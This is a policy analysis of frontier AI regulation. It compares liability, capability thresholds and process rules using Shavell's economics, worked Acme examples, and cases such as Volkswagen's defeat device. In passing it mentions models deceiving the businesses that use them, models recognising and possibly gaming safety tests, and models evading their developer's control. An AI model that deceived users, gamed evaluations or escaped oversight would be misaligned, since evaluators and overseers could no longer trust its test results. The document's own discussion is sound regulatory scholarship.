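# Should frontier AI rules target outcomes, capabilities, or how models are developed?

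## What a rule can target: harm, capability or process

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposed laws that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. Nearly all of it dates from 2023 or later. Lawmakers can make a developer pay for harm its models cause, impose obligations once a model can do certain dangerous things, or prescribe how the developer builds, tests and guards its models. Statutes usually combine all three approaches, which makes arguments about them harder to follow.

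### Frontier models and the harms at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI systems each did one job. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) still found no settled definition beyond that. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on the problem, noticed that people use "frontier" to mean either models at the cutting edge or models above some level of risk. These meanings diverge more every year, because old models drop out of the first group as better ones arrive but stay in the second, which also gains more and more models far behind the leaders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a cutting-edge definition, covering any model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Each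 law has its own definition, usually based on a number such as the computing power used in training.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of such a model into stages. First, the developer gathers and cleans a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model works through billions or trillions of examples. Each time the model gets something wrong, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In post-training, the developer adapts the model to particular kinds of work, partly by rewarding good answers, and alternates this training with tests until the model meets the developer's specifications. Some of these tests, called capability evaluations, check whether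 the model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. Finally, the developer connects the model to other software, such as a web browser or a filter for harmful requests, and puts it to use.

Developers often deploy a model internally first. Their staff use it before the public can, or without the public ever getting it, and outsiders know little about how. A developer can release a model by selling access over the internet, which lets it watch for misuse and make repairs. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which can't be undone. A model's abilities can also improve after training ends, because the same model often solves harder problems when it gets better tools or more computing time for each answer.

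Frontier rules target extreme harms, which California's 2025 frontier law, SB 53, spells out. In the text reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a "catastrophic risk" involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. This list does not include discrimination, disinformation or lost jobs. Toner and Fist point out that such harms mostly do not come from the most advanced systems, so frontier rules would do little about them.

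### The 2023 proposal

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, still shapes much of the debate. It argues that frontier models pose three problems for a regulator. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model. Models also spread. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of LLaMA only with approved researchers, but they were on public websites within about a week. Rules for hospitals or power grids would miss some of these risks, since a criminal with a capable model does not belong to any supervised sector. The paper therefore proposes processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to show governments what developers are doing, and ways to secure compliance,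 from voluntary certification to fines and, for the riskiest activities only, licences. Its first draft of standards calls for risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts, release decisions based on the assessed risk, and monitoring afterwards. The paper concedes that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a statute, and that premature rules could lock in bad requirements.

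ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reports that by August 2026 three states had passed laws on developers' safety frameworks, the written policies in which companies say how they will assess and limit severe risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, and Congress had many bills before it.

### Three targets

An outcome-based rule imposes consequences for harm that has occurred. It usually takes the form of liability, where an injured person sues and a court orders the developer to pay. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm, so the court has to work out what a careful developer would have done. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm its model causes, so the court doesn't have to assess how careful the developer was. The injured person must still prove that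 the model caused the harm.

A capability-based rule applies, or becomes stricter, when a model can do certain things. For example, a rule could ban developers from releasing a model without safeguards if the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Such abilities are hard to measure, so lawmakers often use a proxy that is easier to measure. The most common proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This report treats rules based on training compute as capability-based because lawmakers use compute to estimate capability.

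A process-based rule says what a developer must do while building, testing, securing or releasing a model. Some of these rules demand much more than others. A law can require a company to write and follow its own safety plan, or it can require the company's practices to meet a standard set by someone else. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* criticizes lawmakers for stopping at the first, weaker kind, saying that no law or pending proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. ARI is campaigning for stricter federal rules, but the distinction is real, because a developer could comply with the weaker kind of rule by writing and following a poor plan.

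People often confuse rules about outcomes with rules about uses. A use-based rule depends on what someone uses AI for, and it applies whether or not anyone is harmed. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system's decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things like insurance, healthcare or a job. On their reading, a firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. An outcome-based rule would apply to that firm only if an applicant suffered discrimination. HB 1709 was therefore a process-based rule triggered by use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) conflates uses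 with outcomes when it recommends choosing targets by the "function and consequences" of AI systems, because a regulator can know a system's function in advance but may have to wait years to see its consequences.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to relying on use-based rules at the frontier. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, the businesses that use it may be the ones it deceives, so they are poorly placed to notice the problem, let alone fix it.

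### Trigger, duty, sanction

Dividing a rule into a trigger (who is covered), a duty (what they must do) and a sanction (what happens if they fail) clears up most of the confusion about what it targets. Each part can refer to harm, capability or process, and one rule can use different targets for different parts. Negligence law already does this, since a claim requires harm but the developer's liability depends on its process.

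California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined all three targets. It would have applied to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, a stand-in for capability. It would have regulated process by requiring developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If such a harm occurred, the attorney general could have sought damages.

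SB 53, the law that California did pass, combines harm, capability and process differently. Compute and company revenue determine who is covered. The main duty is to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty even if nobody has been hurt. Harm appears mostly in the definitions, where it is mixed with capability. A California Assembly committee recorded that drafters folded the bill's definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk".

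A rule's trigger can also be something other than harm, capability or process. Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research, arguing that firms change more slowly than models do. This trigger determines only which companies are covered, not what they must do.

Companies make these choices in their own policies too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, depends on the compute thresholds in those laws, but the company's older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, does not.

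### One model, from training to accident

Suppose a company called Acme starts planning a new model in January and trains it from March to June. In July, its testers find that the model can break into the control systems of power stations without an expert operating it. Acme's engineers begin using the model for their own work in August, and the public gets access in October. In December, a criminal group uses prompts to bypass the model's safeguards, then uses it to black out a region for a week, and patients die in hospitals without power.

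A pure process-based rule applies to Acme in January. It can require a risk assessment and secure servers before training begins. Because it applies so early, it would impose the same burden on a rival whose model turned out to be harmless.

A rule based purely on capability starts to apply in July, and only because Acme ran the right test. If Acme had tested only for biological capabilities, the rule would not have applied until someone discovered the ability another way. Lawmakers can make the rule apply from January by basing it on training compute instead, since Acme knows its computing budget before training begins. But the rule would then cover some large models that cannot attack a power station and miss some small ones that can.

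Under a pure outcome-based rule, nothing happens to Acme until December, when the families can sue. But its executives may well have anticipated the lawsuits in January, and a company that expects to pay for disasters has a reason to prevent them. How well this threat works depends partly on whether Acme could afford the damages.

If the accident happened in August instead, when only Acme's staff had the model, a capability-based rule that restricts release would not yet apply, however alarming the July results were. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an actual model the company had not yet released, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in its own policy. It also acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable. Anderljung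 and colleagues had already argued in 2023 for rules that start during development, partly because someone could steal a model before its release.

### Three tests for a rule

How good a rule is depends on whether anyone can measure its target, whether developers can evade it, and whether it acts in time. These questions are adapted from a list in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested around the time of the SB 1047 veto. The report's list is about triggers, and covers when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The same questions work for duties and sanctions.

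Each target poses a different measurement problem. Deaths and damage are usually easy to see but may be hard to trace to one model. A capability evaluation gives a result, but people can disagree about whether the test was sound. For process rules, an inspector can easily confirm that a safety plan exists, but it is much harder to establish that the plan makes anyone safer. It also matters who does the measuring. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether they were breaking the rule or fell outside it.

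People tend to find ways around whatever a rule measures. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, so people split large sums into smaller ones, and Toner and Fist expect AI developers to be just as inventive in accounting for training compute. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* adds that a developer can get the same worrying result by switching to a technique the rule does not mention. Measuring dangerous abilities directly would solve that problem but create an incentive that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider perverse, since a company that would be regulated for finding a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. Process-based rules invite paperwork, and a company can escape some of its liability if it has too little money to pay.

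The targets differ most in when developers can assess them. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can estimate compute before training, gets evaluation results only after development, and learns a model's effect on the world only after release. Some duties become impossible to meet if the trigger comes too late. For example, a company cannot take care over its training data if it learns only after release that the law covered it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges that tying rules to capabilities would be more direct than tying them to compute, but favours compute because people often learn what a model can do only once it is trained or even in use. This tension is hard to avoid because the quantities closest to the harm are generally the last to become known.

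Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act before the evidence is in, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm.

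## Economic theory on liability and safety rules

Economists have long studied a version of this choice. A government can let people take risks and make them pay for any harm, or it can set safety rules in advance. Later work still builds on two papers by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine which approach works better: whether the authorities or the people creating a risk know more about it, whether those people could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

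### Shavell's model

The companion paper, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, models the first three factors mathematically. A party spends x on care, and more care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. A party that expects to pay for all the harm it does minimises the same total, so it chooses that level without a rule requiring it. But it pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability q, and it can't pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the two. If q is below one or y is below h, the party takes too little care.

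In Shavell's model, the regulator's weakness is that it can't tell how dangerous each party is. It knows only how harm varies across all parties, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits a party of average dangerousness, so safer parties spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little. Regulation does better than liability when the probability of suit (q) or the party's assets (y) are low enough, or when the parties are similar enough for one standard to fit them all.

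Shavell illustrates this with small accidents that do from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. The best uniform rule requires $86.12 of care. Liability alone works better than that rule if parties each have $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance. The rule works better if they each have $60,000 and a 50% chance.

In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell which parties are more dangerous, but capability evaluations give a real regulator a rough way to do so. If the tests separate dangerous models from harmless ones, the regulator can set a stricter standard for the dangerous group, and each standard will fit its group better than a single standard would. In this framework, a capability-based trigger makes process-based duties less wasteful, and how much it helps depends on how well the tests measure danger.

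### A $10 billion accident

Suppose that Acme, the imaginary developer whose model blacked out a region, could cause an accident that does $10 billion of harm. A $30 million precaution would cut the probability of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. This reduces the expected harm by $50 million (0.5% of $10 billion), so the precaution is worth its price. Under strict liability, if Acme can pay in full and courts always hold it liable, the damages it expects to pay also fall by $50 million, so it buys the precaution.

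If Acme has only $4 billion, it can't lose more than that. The precaution then saves it half a percent of $4 billion, or $20 million, so Acme doesn't buy it. If Acme has enough money but only a 50% chance of being held liable, the precaution saves it $25 million, and it still doesn't buy it. In general, Acme buys the precaution only when the amount it could pay, multiplied by its chance of being held liable, is more than $6 billion.

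Now suppose Acme is liable only if it was negligent, and the court can always tell that a careful developer would have spent the $30 million. If Acme spends it, Acme owes nothing even if the accident happens anyway, so the precaution eliminates Acme's expected liability instead of halving it.

| Acme's situation | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Buys the $30 million precaution? |
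|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay $10 billion, always liable | $50 million | $100 million | Yes under both |
| Can pay $4 billion, always liable | $20 million | $40 million | Only under negligence |
| Can pay $10 billion, liable half the time | $25 million | $50 million | Only under negligence |
| Can pay $4 billion, liable half the time | $10 million | $20 million | No under both |

So a well-informed court can get a company to take care even if the company could pay for less than half of the harm. But under negligence, a careful Acme does not pay for the remaining 0.5% risk, an expected harm of $50 million, so it may build a larger number of risky models than it would if it had to pay. The court also has to know what a careful developer would have done, which is hard to determine for frontier AI.

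A regulator can order the precaution regardless of how much money Acme has. But suppose it misjudges the technology and orders an $80 million precaution that reduces risk by the same amount. Society then spends $80 million to save $50 million, a net loss of $30 million. That is worse than doing nothing, which forfeits only the $20 million net gain from the good precaution. If the regulator always orders one precaution or the other, it has to pick the right one more than 60% of the time to do better than having no rule and no precaution.

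### The four factors at the frontier

Developers know more than governments about how their own models work, which favours liability. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the report by Bommasani and colleagues, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that companies are often best placed to find cheap ways of reducing risk. Under prescriptive rules, officials must choose precautions before anyone has established which ones work.

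However, a company can understand its model well and still misjudge the danger. Its engineers may know little about what stops a novice from growing a virus, or which criminal groups are looking for help. Shavell extended his economic model to cover a regulator that knows something about the risk that the parties don't. If the parties underestimate the risk, liability leads them to take even less care than if they judged it correctly, and a safety rule can correct this. A government could have such knowledge from secret intelligence about weapons programmes.

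*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a related problem. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, influences a company through its own estimate of the risk, so the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. If Acme wrongly believes that its accident risk is 0.1% and that the precaution would halve it, it expects the precaution to save $5 million and declines to take it, however rich it is.

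People harmed by AI may not sue the developer, or may not win if they do. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. One who does find out must connect the loss to the developer, possibly through another company that adapted the model. A court may also decide that the developer could not have foreseen the crime, and American states have disagreed about similar claims against gun makers. Harms such as election interference involve no injury or property damage to sue over. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, add that developers' secrecy about testing and safety measures makes liability hard to establish.

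Weil and Arnold are more optimistic, because they expect that people will generally be able to trace AI harms to particular systems, whereas harms from greenhouse gases can't be traced to particular emitters. This is plausible for a week-long blackout, which investigators would spend months on, but much less so for a stolen password. Frontier rules are mostly about large-scale harms like the blackout. Even in those cases, if the attacker ran a downloaded model on private computers, the developer would have no record of it.

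Administrative cost seems to matter least. Shavell notes that liability has an advantage because courts get involved only after harm, while someone has to check compliance with a safety rule whether or not harm occurs. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a 1994 book chapter, likewise finds that tort law may be cheaper for very rare events. If a lawsuit over Acme's blackout would cost $500 million and has a 1% chance of happening, its expected cost is $5 million. But there are few frontier developers, so supervising them would also be cheap compared with the harm at stake.

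### Can developers pay?

The judgment-proof problem, once the simplest objection to relying on liability for AI, is now a weaker objection for the leading companies. The largest frontier developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and Google's parent company is worth well over a trillion. All of them are worth more than the $6 billion that makes the precaution worthwhile in the example. They could also pay for many of the incidents that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic. An accident that killed 51 people, for example, would cost $510 million if a court valued each death at $10 million.

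A larger disaster could do more harm than a developer could pay for. At the same $10 million a death, a pandemic that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, and liability would give a developer worth $1 trillion reason to weigh only a tenth of it. Courts might make the developer pay even less, because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, judges sometimes limit liability they consider enormous or indeterminate.

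A company's market value also overstates what victims could collect. Most of that value reflects the profits investors expect in the future, and a disaster that destroyed trust in the company's models would lower those expectations just as the claims arrived. The risk of that loss gives shareholders a reason for caution that Shavell's model leaves out, but the loss would not compensate victims.

Not every developer is rich. A start-up may have little beyond its computers and its debts, and a company close to bankruptcy has little left to lose. A small company that publishes its model's weights can give millions of people access to a dangerous model without earning much from it. Even a rich company can put risky work in a thinly funded subsidiary, since parent companies usually aren't liable for their subsidiaries' debts. Toner and Fist observed that dangerous abilities spread over time to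 models far behind the leading ones, so the judgment-proof problem will tend to move from the leading developers to the companies that follow them.

### Proposed repairs

If those who cause harm often escape liability, courts can raise damages for the ones they catch. Economists' standard formula divides the harm by the probability of liability. If Acme had a 50% chance of being held liable, it would owe $20 billion for a $10 billion accident. Its expected saving from the precaution would return to $50 million, so it would buy the precaution. But the court would need to know the 50% figure, and Acme would need much more money to pay the damages. With $4 billion, Acme can't pay even the original damages, so doubling them changes nothing. The formula also fails where nobody would sue.

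Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way to hold companies liable for the risk of catastrophes that no company could pay for and no insurer would cover. Courts would award punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss, when a model did limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require either. The company would in effect pay for the catastrophe after a near miss, because an actual catastrophe could leave it bankrupt or leave no courts to enforce a judgment.

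This could work if near misses are likely enough to keep the damages for each one within what developers can pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, a court can charge $10 billion for each one, and the developer's expected liability equals the full $1 billion. If the chance is only 1%, the court has to charge $100 billion, which few developers could pay. The scheme doesn't cover a catastrophe that comes without warning. It also doesn't reward a precaution that prevents the catastrophe but not the near misses, because the developer would owe the same damages.

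Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. Weil and Arnold reject a tax on AI risk as impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. Evidence from the near miss itself would help a court, but much of the difficulty would remain. Developers would also have a strong motive to hide near misses, so the proposal would probably need a process-based rule to support it, such as a duty to report incidents.

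Compulsory insurance deals more directly with a lack of assets. Suppose the law requires Acme, which has $4 billion in assets, to buy $10 billion of cover. A fair premium, ignoring the insurer's costs, is $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. Acme buys the precaution because doing so saves it the full $50 million. This works only if the insurer can see whether Acme has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and Acme saves nothing. Insurance would then weaken Acme's incentive to take the precaution, which without cover would reduce its expected liability by $20 million.

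Some scholars therefore see insurers as private regulators. *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argues that courts learn only what the two sides bring them and that agencies often inspect a small sample of what they regulate. Insurers can set standards and monitor safety instead, and they lose money when they misjudge a risk.

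van der Merwe and colleagues see some promise in this but note that critics think insurers' influence over their customers is often overstated. Insurers usually cap what they will pay, and they may refuse to cover unprecedented disasters of unknown probability. America's nuclear law illustrates the limit. According to Kierans and colleagues, it caps liability for a reactor accident at the most insurance the industry can get, and the damage could be greater than that. Insurance also can't replace liability. Weil and Arnold argue that a company with no prospect of having to pay has no reason to buy cover, and that if a law forces it to, the premium will not track the risk.

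### Should liability come second?

van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should have an important but subsidiary role. If they had to choose, they would probably take regulation. They still want liability to fill the gap until good regulation exists, and to supplement it afterwards. Courts can judge precautions case by case as the technology changes, and companies would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Liability can also push a company beyond the legal minimum, because American courts usually treat compliance with regulations as evidence of care and not as a complete defence.

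Weil and Arnold give the best reply. They think the case for liability is particularly strong for extreme risks, because uncertainty about those risks is greatest and officials are therefore least able to say what developers should do. Liability also needs less political agreement. People who think catastrophe is unlikely can still accept a rule that charges developers only if one happens, whereas a costly safety mandate makes everyone pay in advance.

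The disagreement is about which of Shavell's factors matters more. Weil and Arnold are right that regulators know least about extreme risks, but these are also the risks that companies are least able to pay for. A company's better knowledge of a risk doesn't help if it has no financial reason to act on it. If a disaster costs billions and investigators can trace its cause, liability may well do more than a clumsy rule to make a rich developer careful. If it costs trillions, liability depends on something like Weil's near-miss damages, which no court has shown it could calculate. The subsidiary view is stronger for disasters of that size, though it leaves largely open whether regulators would choose good precautions.

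van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that liability can distort behaviour if it takes the form of negligence. A company may avoid investigating a danger because its own records could help a victim's lawyer, much as a capability-based rule can discourage testing. To prevent this, they suggest requiring companies to investigate and document risks, or using strict liability for some of them. A process-based duty can thus produce the evidence that a liability system needs.

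### Why rules and liability can work together

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to combine the two approaches. In the working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) consider a company that can pay for all the harm it causes and is always sued after an accident, but doesn't know how much care a court will demand.

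Extra care makes accidents less likely and improves the odds that a court will find such a company careful enough. If the company has a good idea of how much care a court will require, a little extra care improves those odds a lot, so the company tends to spend too much on care. If it has very little idea, extra care adds little legal protection, and the company spends too little. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology for which the required level of care is very uncertain. Frontier AI looks similar. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models, and precedents may come slowly because most claims settle before judgment.

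Suppose, for example, that after a blackout a court would find Acme negligent 50% of the time if it had skipped the $30 million precaution, and 45% of the time if it had taken it. Skipping the precaution leaves Acme with $50 million in expected damages. Taking it costs $30 million plus $22.5 million in expected damages, or $52.5 million in total. Acme therefore skips the precaution, even though it could pay every claim and would certainly be sued.

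A minimum safety rule helps because the company then knows that the court will not set its standard of care below the minimum. In the model, this makes the company take more care, often more than the rule itself requires. Kolstad and colleagues therefore conclude that the minimum should usually be lower than the ideal level of care, since liability will lead companies to make up the difference. If companies are already overspending on safety because they fear the courts, adding a rule increases the waste. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needs one further, mild assumption.

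Shavell reaches a similar result by a different route. In his example of small accidents, the best safety rule requires $86.12 of care when there is no liability. When liability backs up the rule, and parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a suit, the best rule requires only $70. When they have $60,000 and a 50% chance, liability is too weak to help and the best rule stays at $86.12. How strict a safety rule should be therefore depends on how strong liability is. If lawmakers weaken liability, for instance with a safe harbour that protects companies meeting a set standard, the standard may need to be higher.

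Another reason to use both liability and safety rules is that money can't fully compensate for death or serious injury. In *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach show that when potential victims can also affect their own exposure to the danger, negligence liability alone is inefficient and adding a safety rule may be best.

None of these economic models is enough to determine how strict either approach should be for frontier AI. They assume a known relationship between spending on care and the chance of an accident. Nobody has measured that relationship for frontier AI, and the 1% and 0.5% in Acme's case are invented. The economic models also leave out competition between developers, which could put a company at a disadvantage if it delays a release to make it safer.

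The models also simplify regulators. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the authorities set and enforce the minimum level of care without error, and Shavell acknowledges that interest groups influence actual choices between liability and regulation. In both models, the regulator specifies a definite level of care. A law that tells a company to write and follow its own safety plan may not specify one, so the theory gives little reason to expect such a law to have the same effect as a safety standard.

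## Evidence from other regulated industries

For decades, American laws have required food and chemical companies to write their own safety plans. In other industries, governments have tested products against a fixed standard, exempted firms below a certain size or relied on lawsuits. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these rules. The comparisons with AI are imperfect because few of these industries changed as fast as AI does, and most had frequent accidents to learn from.

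### Technology, performance or planning

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort safety rules by the stage of a company's work that they target. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or steps, such as a particular filter on a factory chimney. Performance-based regulation sets a required result, such as a limit on chimney emissions, and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires the company to study its own hazards and plan how to control them.

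Rules about technology and rules about management are both process-based. A performance standard differs from an outcome-based rule because a company can break the standard before anyone is hurt. A ban on releasing models with a certain dangerous ability would be a performance standard, and a capability evaluation would test whether a company complied.

In this scheme, the best kind of rule depends on how similar the companies are and how cheaply a regulator can measure the harm they do, or something closely correlated with it.

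| | Harm easy to measure | Harm hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies alike, technology stable | Technology or performance rules | Technology rules |
| Companies differ, or technology changes | Performance rules | Management rules |

The few frontier developers train their models in broadly similar ways at any one time, but their methods change within months. A regulator who prescribed safeguards in 2023 would have designed them for chatbots that answered one question at a time. The harm is also hard to measure, because catastrophes are too rare to count and a model's test results are a proxy of uncertain accuracy. Frontier AI therefore belongs in the bottom right of the table, with management rules.

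*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) also recommends management-based regulation for AI, mainly because general-purpose models have too many uses for uniform performance tests. Regulators can test a car's AI-assisted brakes the same way as any other brakes, but no such test exists for a chatbot. This argument is weaker for frontier rules, which cover a short list of extreme harms, because a regulator doesn't need to test every use of a model to learn whether it can help make a nerve agent.

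Management rules also have a weakness that the table doesn't show. Regulators resort to them when they know too little to prescribe equipment or measure results, and the same ignorance makes it hard to tell a good plan from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies are unlikely to carry out costly plans unless the regulator can check both the planning and what follows.

### Performance standards for houses and cars

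New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code to encourage innovation and efficiency. The code took effect on 1 January 1993, according to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*. Builders could use any method that met the code's objectives. May (2004) explains in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* that either the local council or a private firm could certify the work, and that councils had to accept the private firms' certificates. The law didn't require anyone to inspect a building during construction.

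Many builders chose cheap wall panels and synthetic stucco, and a 1995 change to the timber standard let them use untreated pine, which rots easily when wet. Rain got trapped behind the walls. The code gave little guidance on how to keep moisture out, and neither councils nor private certifiers could judge how the new walls would perform. Developers could build where the council was lenient or pick a private certifier. May describes the result as a race to the bottom. Cost estimates collected by Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, range from NZ$11.3 billion for 42,000 buildings to NZ$23 billion for 89,000.

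May does not think the performance standard itself caused the crisis. Similar walls leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive rules, but the authorities there reacted sooner. Vancouver suspended their use until Canada had updated its code, whereas the problem in New Zealand grew for years. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* likewise blames weak feedback from local authorities and confusion over who should analyse failures. New Zealand kept performance-based rules when it overhauled the system in 2004, although *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the new version as more conservative.

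A frontier law that let developers choose and pay their own auditors would recreate part of this arrangement, especially while experts still disagree about what a competent audit involves. AI regulators would have one advantage over New Zealand's, because a single agency could review every frontier model but could never have visited every building site. But their auditors' mistakes could be harder to discover. A building certifier's mistake eventually becomes visible when a wall rots, while an evaluation that misses a dangerous ability may go uncorrected until someone uses that ability.

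Volkswagen had a much more precise standard to meet, a numerical limit on exhaust fumes that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked with a laboratory test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars with software that fully turned on the pollution controls only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, explains that the software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

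Volkswagen's deception lasted nearly seven years, and outsiders exposed it. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, to measure emissions on the road. Their results prompted the official investigation described in DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA could have anticipated the problem. In the 1990s, manufacturers of truck engines had programmed them to pass the official test and then pollute more on long drives. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that these engines emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

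A company can also honestly pass a badly designed test and still cause harm. American regulators once tested airbags only with dummies the size of an average man. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) reports that airbags meeting this standard killed children and small adults in otherwise minor crashes. Regulators then added dummies of other sizes. A capability evaluation that uses only one kind of attacker, or only questions in English, could have a similar gap, but there might be no series of small accidents to alert regulators to it.

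AI models can also recognise some tests, and may do so without anyone having programmed them to. This makes cheating harder to prove than at Volkswagen, where investigators could look for the software and the people who ordered it. The equivalent of a road test is also harder to run, because researchers can attach a sensor to an exhaust pipe but can't safely wait to see whether a model helps a real terrorist. They can still vary their tests and keep them secret, which would have defeated software written to recognise one fixed procedure. Drawing on consumer products and energy, Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should use companies' expertise but have someone independent verify the companies' safety claims.

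### Size thresholds

A capability-based rule usually needs a cut-off, and companies change their behaviour to stay below cut-offs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied French labour laws that apply to firms with at least 50 employees in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). In data from 1995 to 2007, they found that firms clustered just below the limit and that the number of firms dropped sharply above it. They estimated that the laws burdened larger firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. The laws cost the economy about 3.4% of GDP, because productive firms stayed too small and French wages did not adjust fully.

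American companies responded similarly to a financial threshold. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other firms, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies to assess their internal financial controls and have auditors check them. Regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies whose outside investors held less than $75 million in shares. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies tried to stay below the threshold by investing less, paying out more cash to shareholders and releasing more bad news, all of which can hold down the value of their shares.

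A developer could similarly stop training just below a compute threshold, or choose a counting method that gives a lower figure. But a leading developer that holds back its model may lose customers to a rival, which is a greater loss than the one worker a French firm gives up by stopping at 49 employees. Bunching is therefore more likely among companies somewhat behind the frontier, for which compliance costs are large relative to the gain from a slightly bigger model.

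Bunching mainly reduced production in France, but in AI it could deprive the public of the protection the law was meant to provide, because a developer that stays just below a compute threshold could still build a dangerous model.

### When safety plans work

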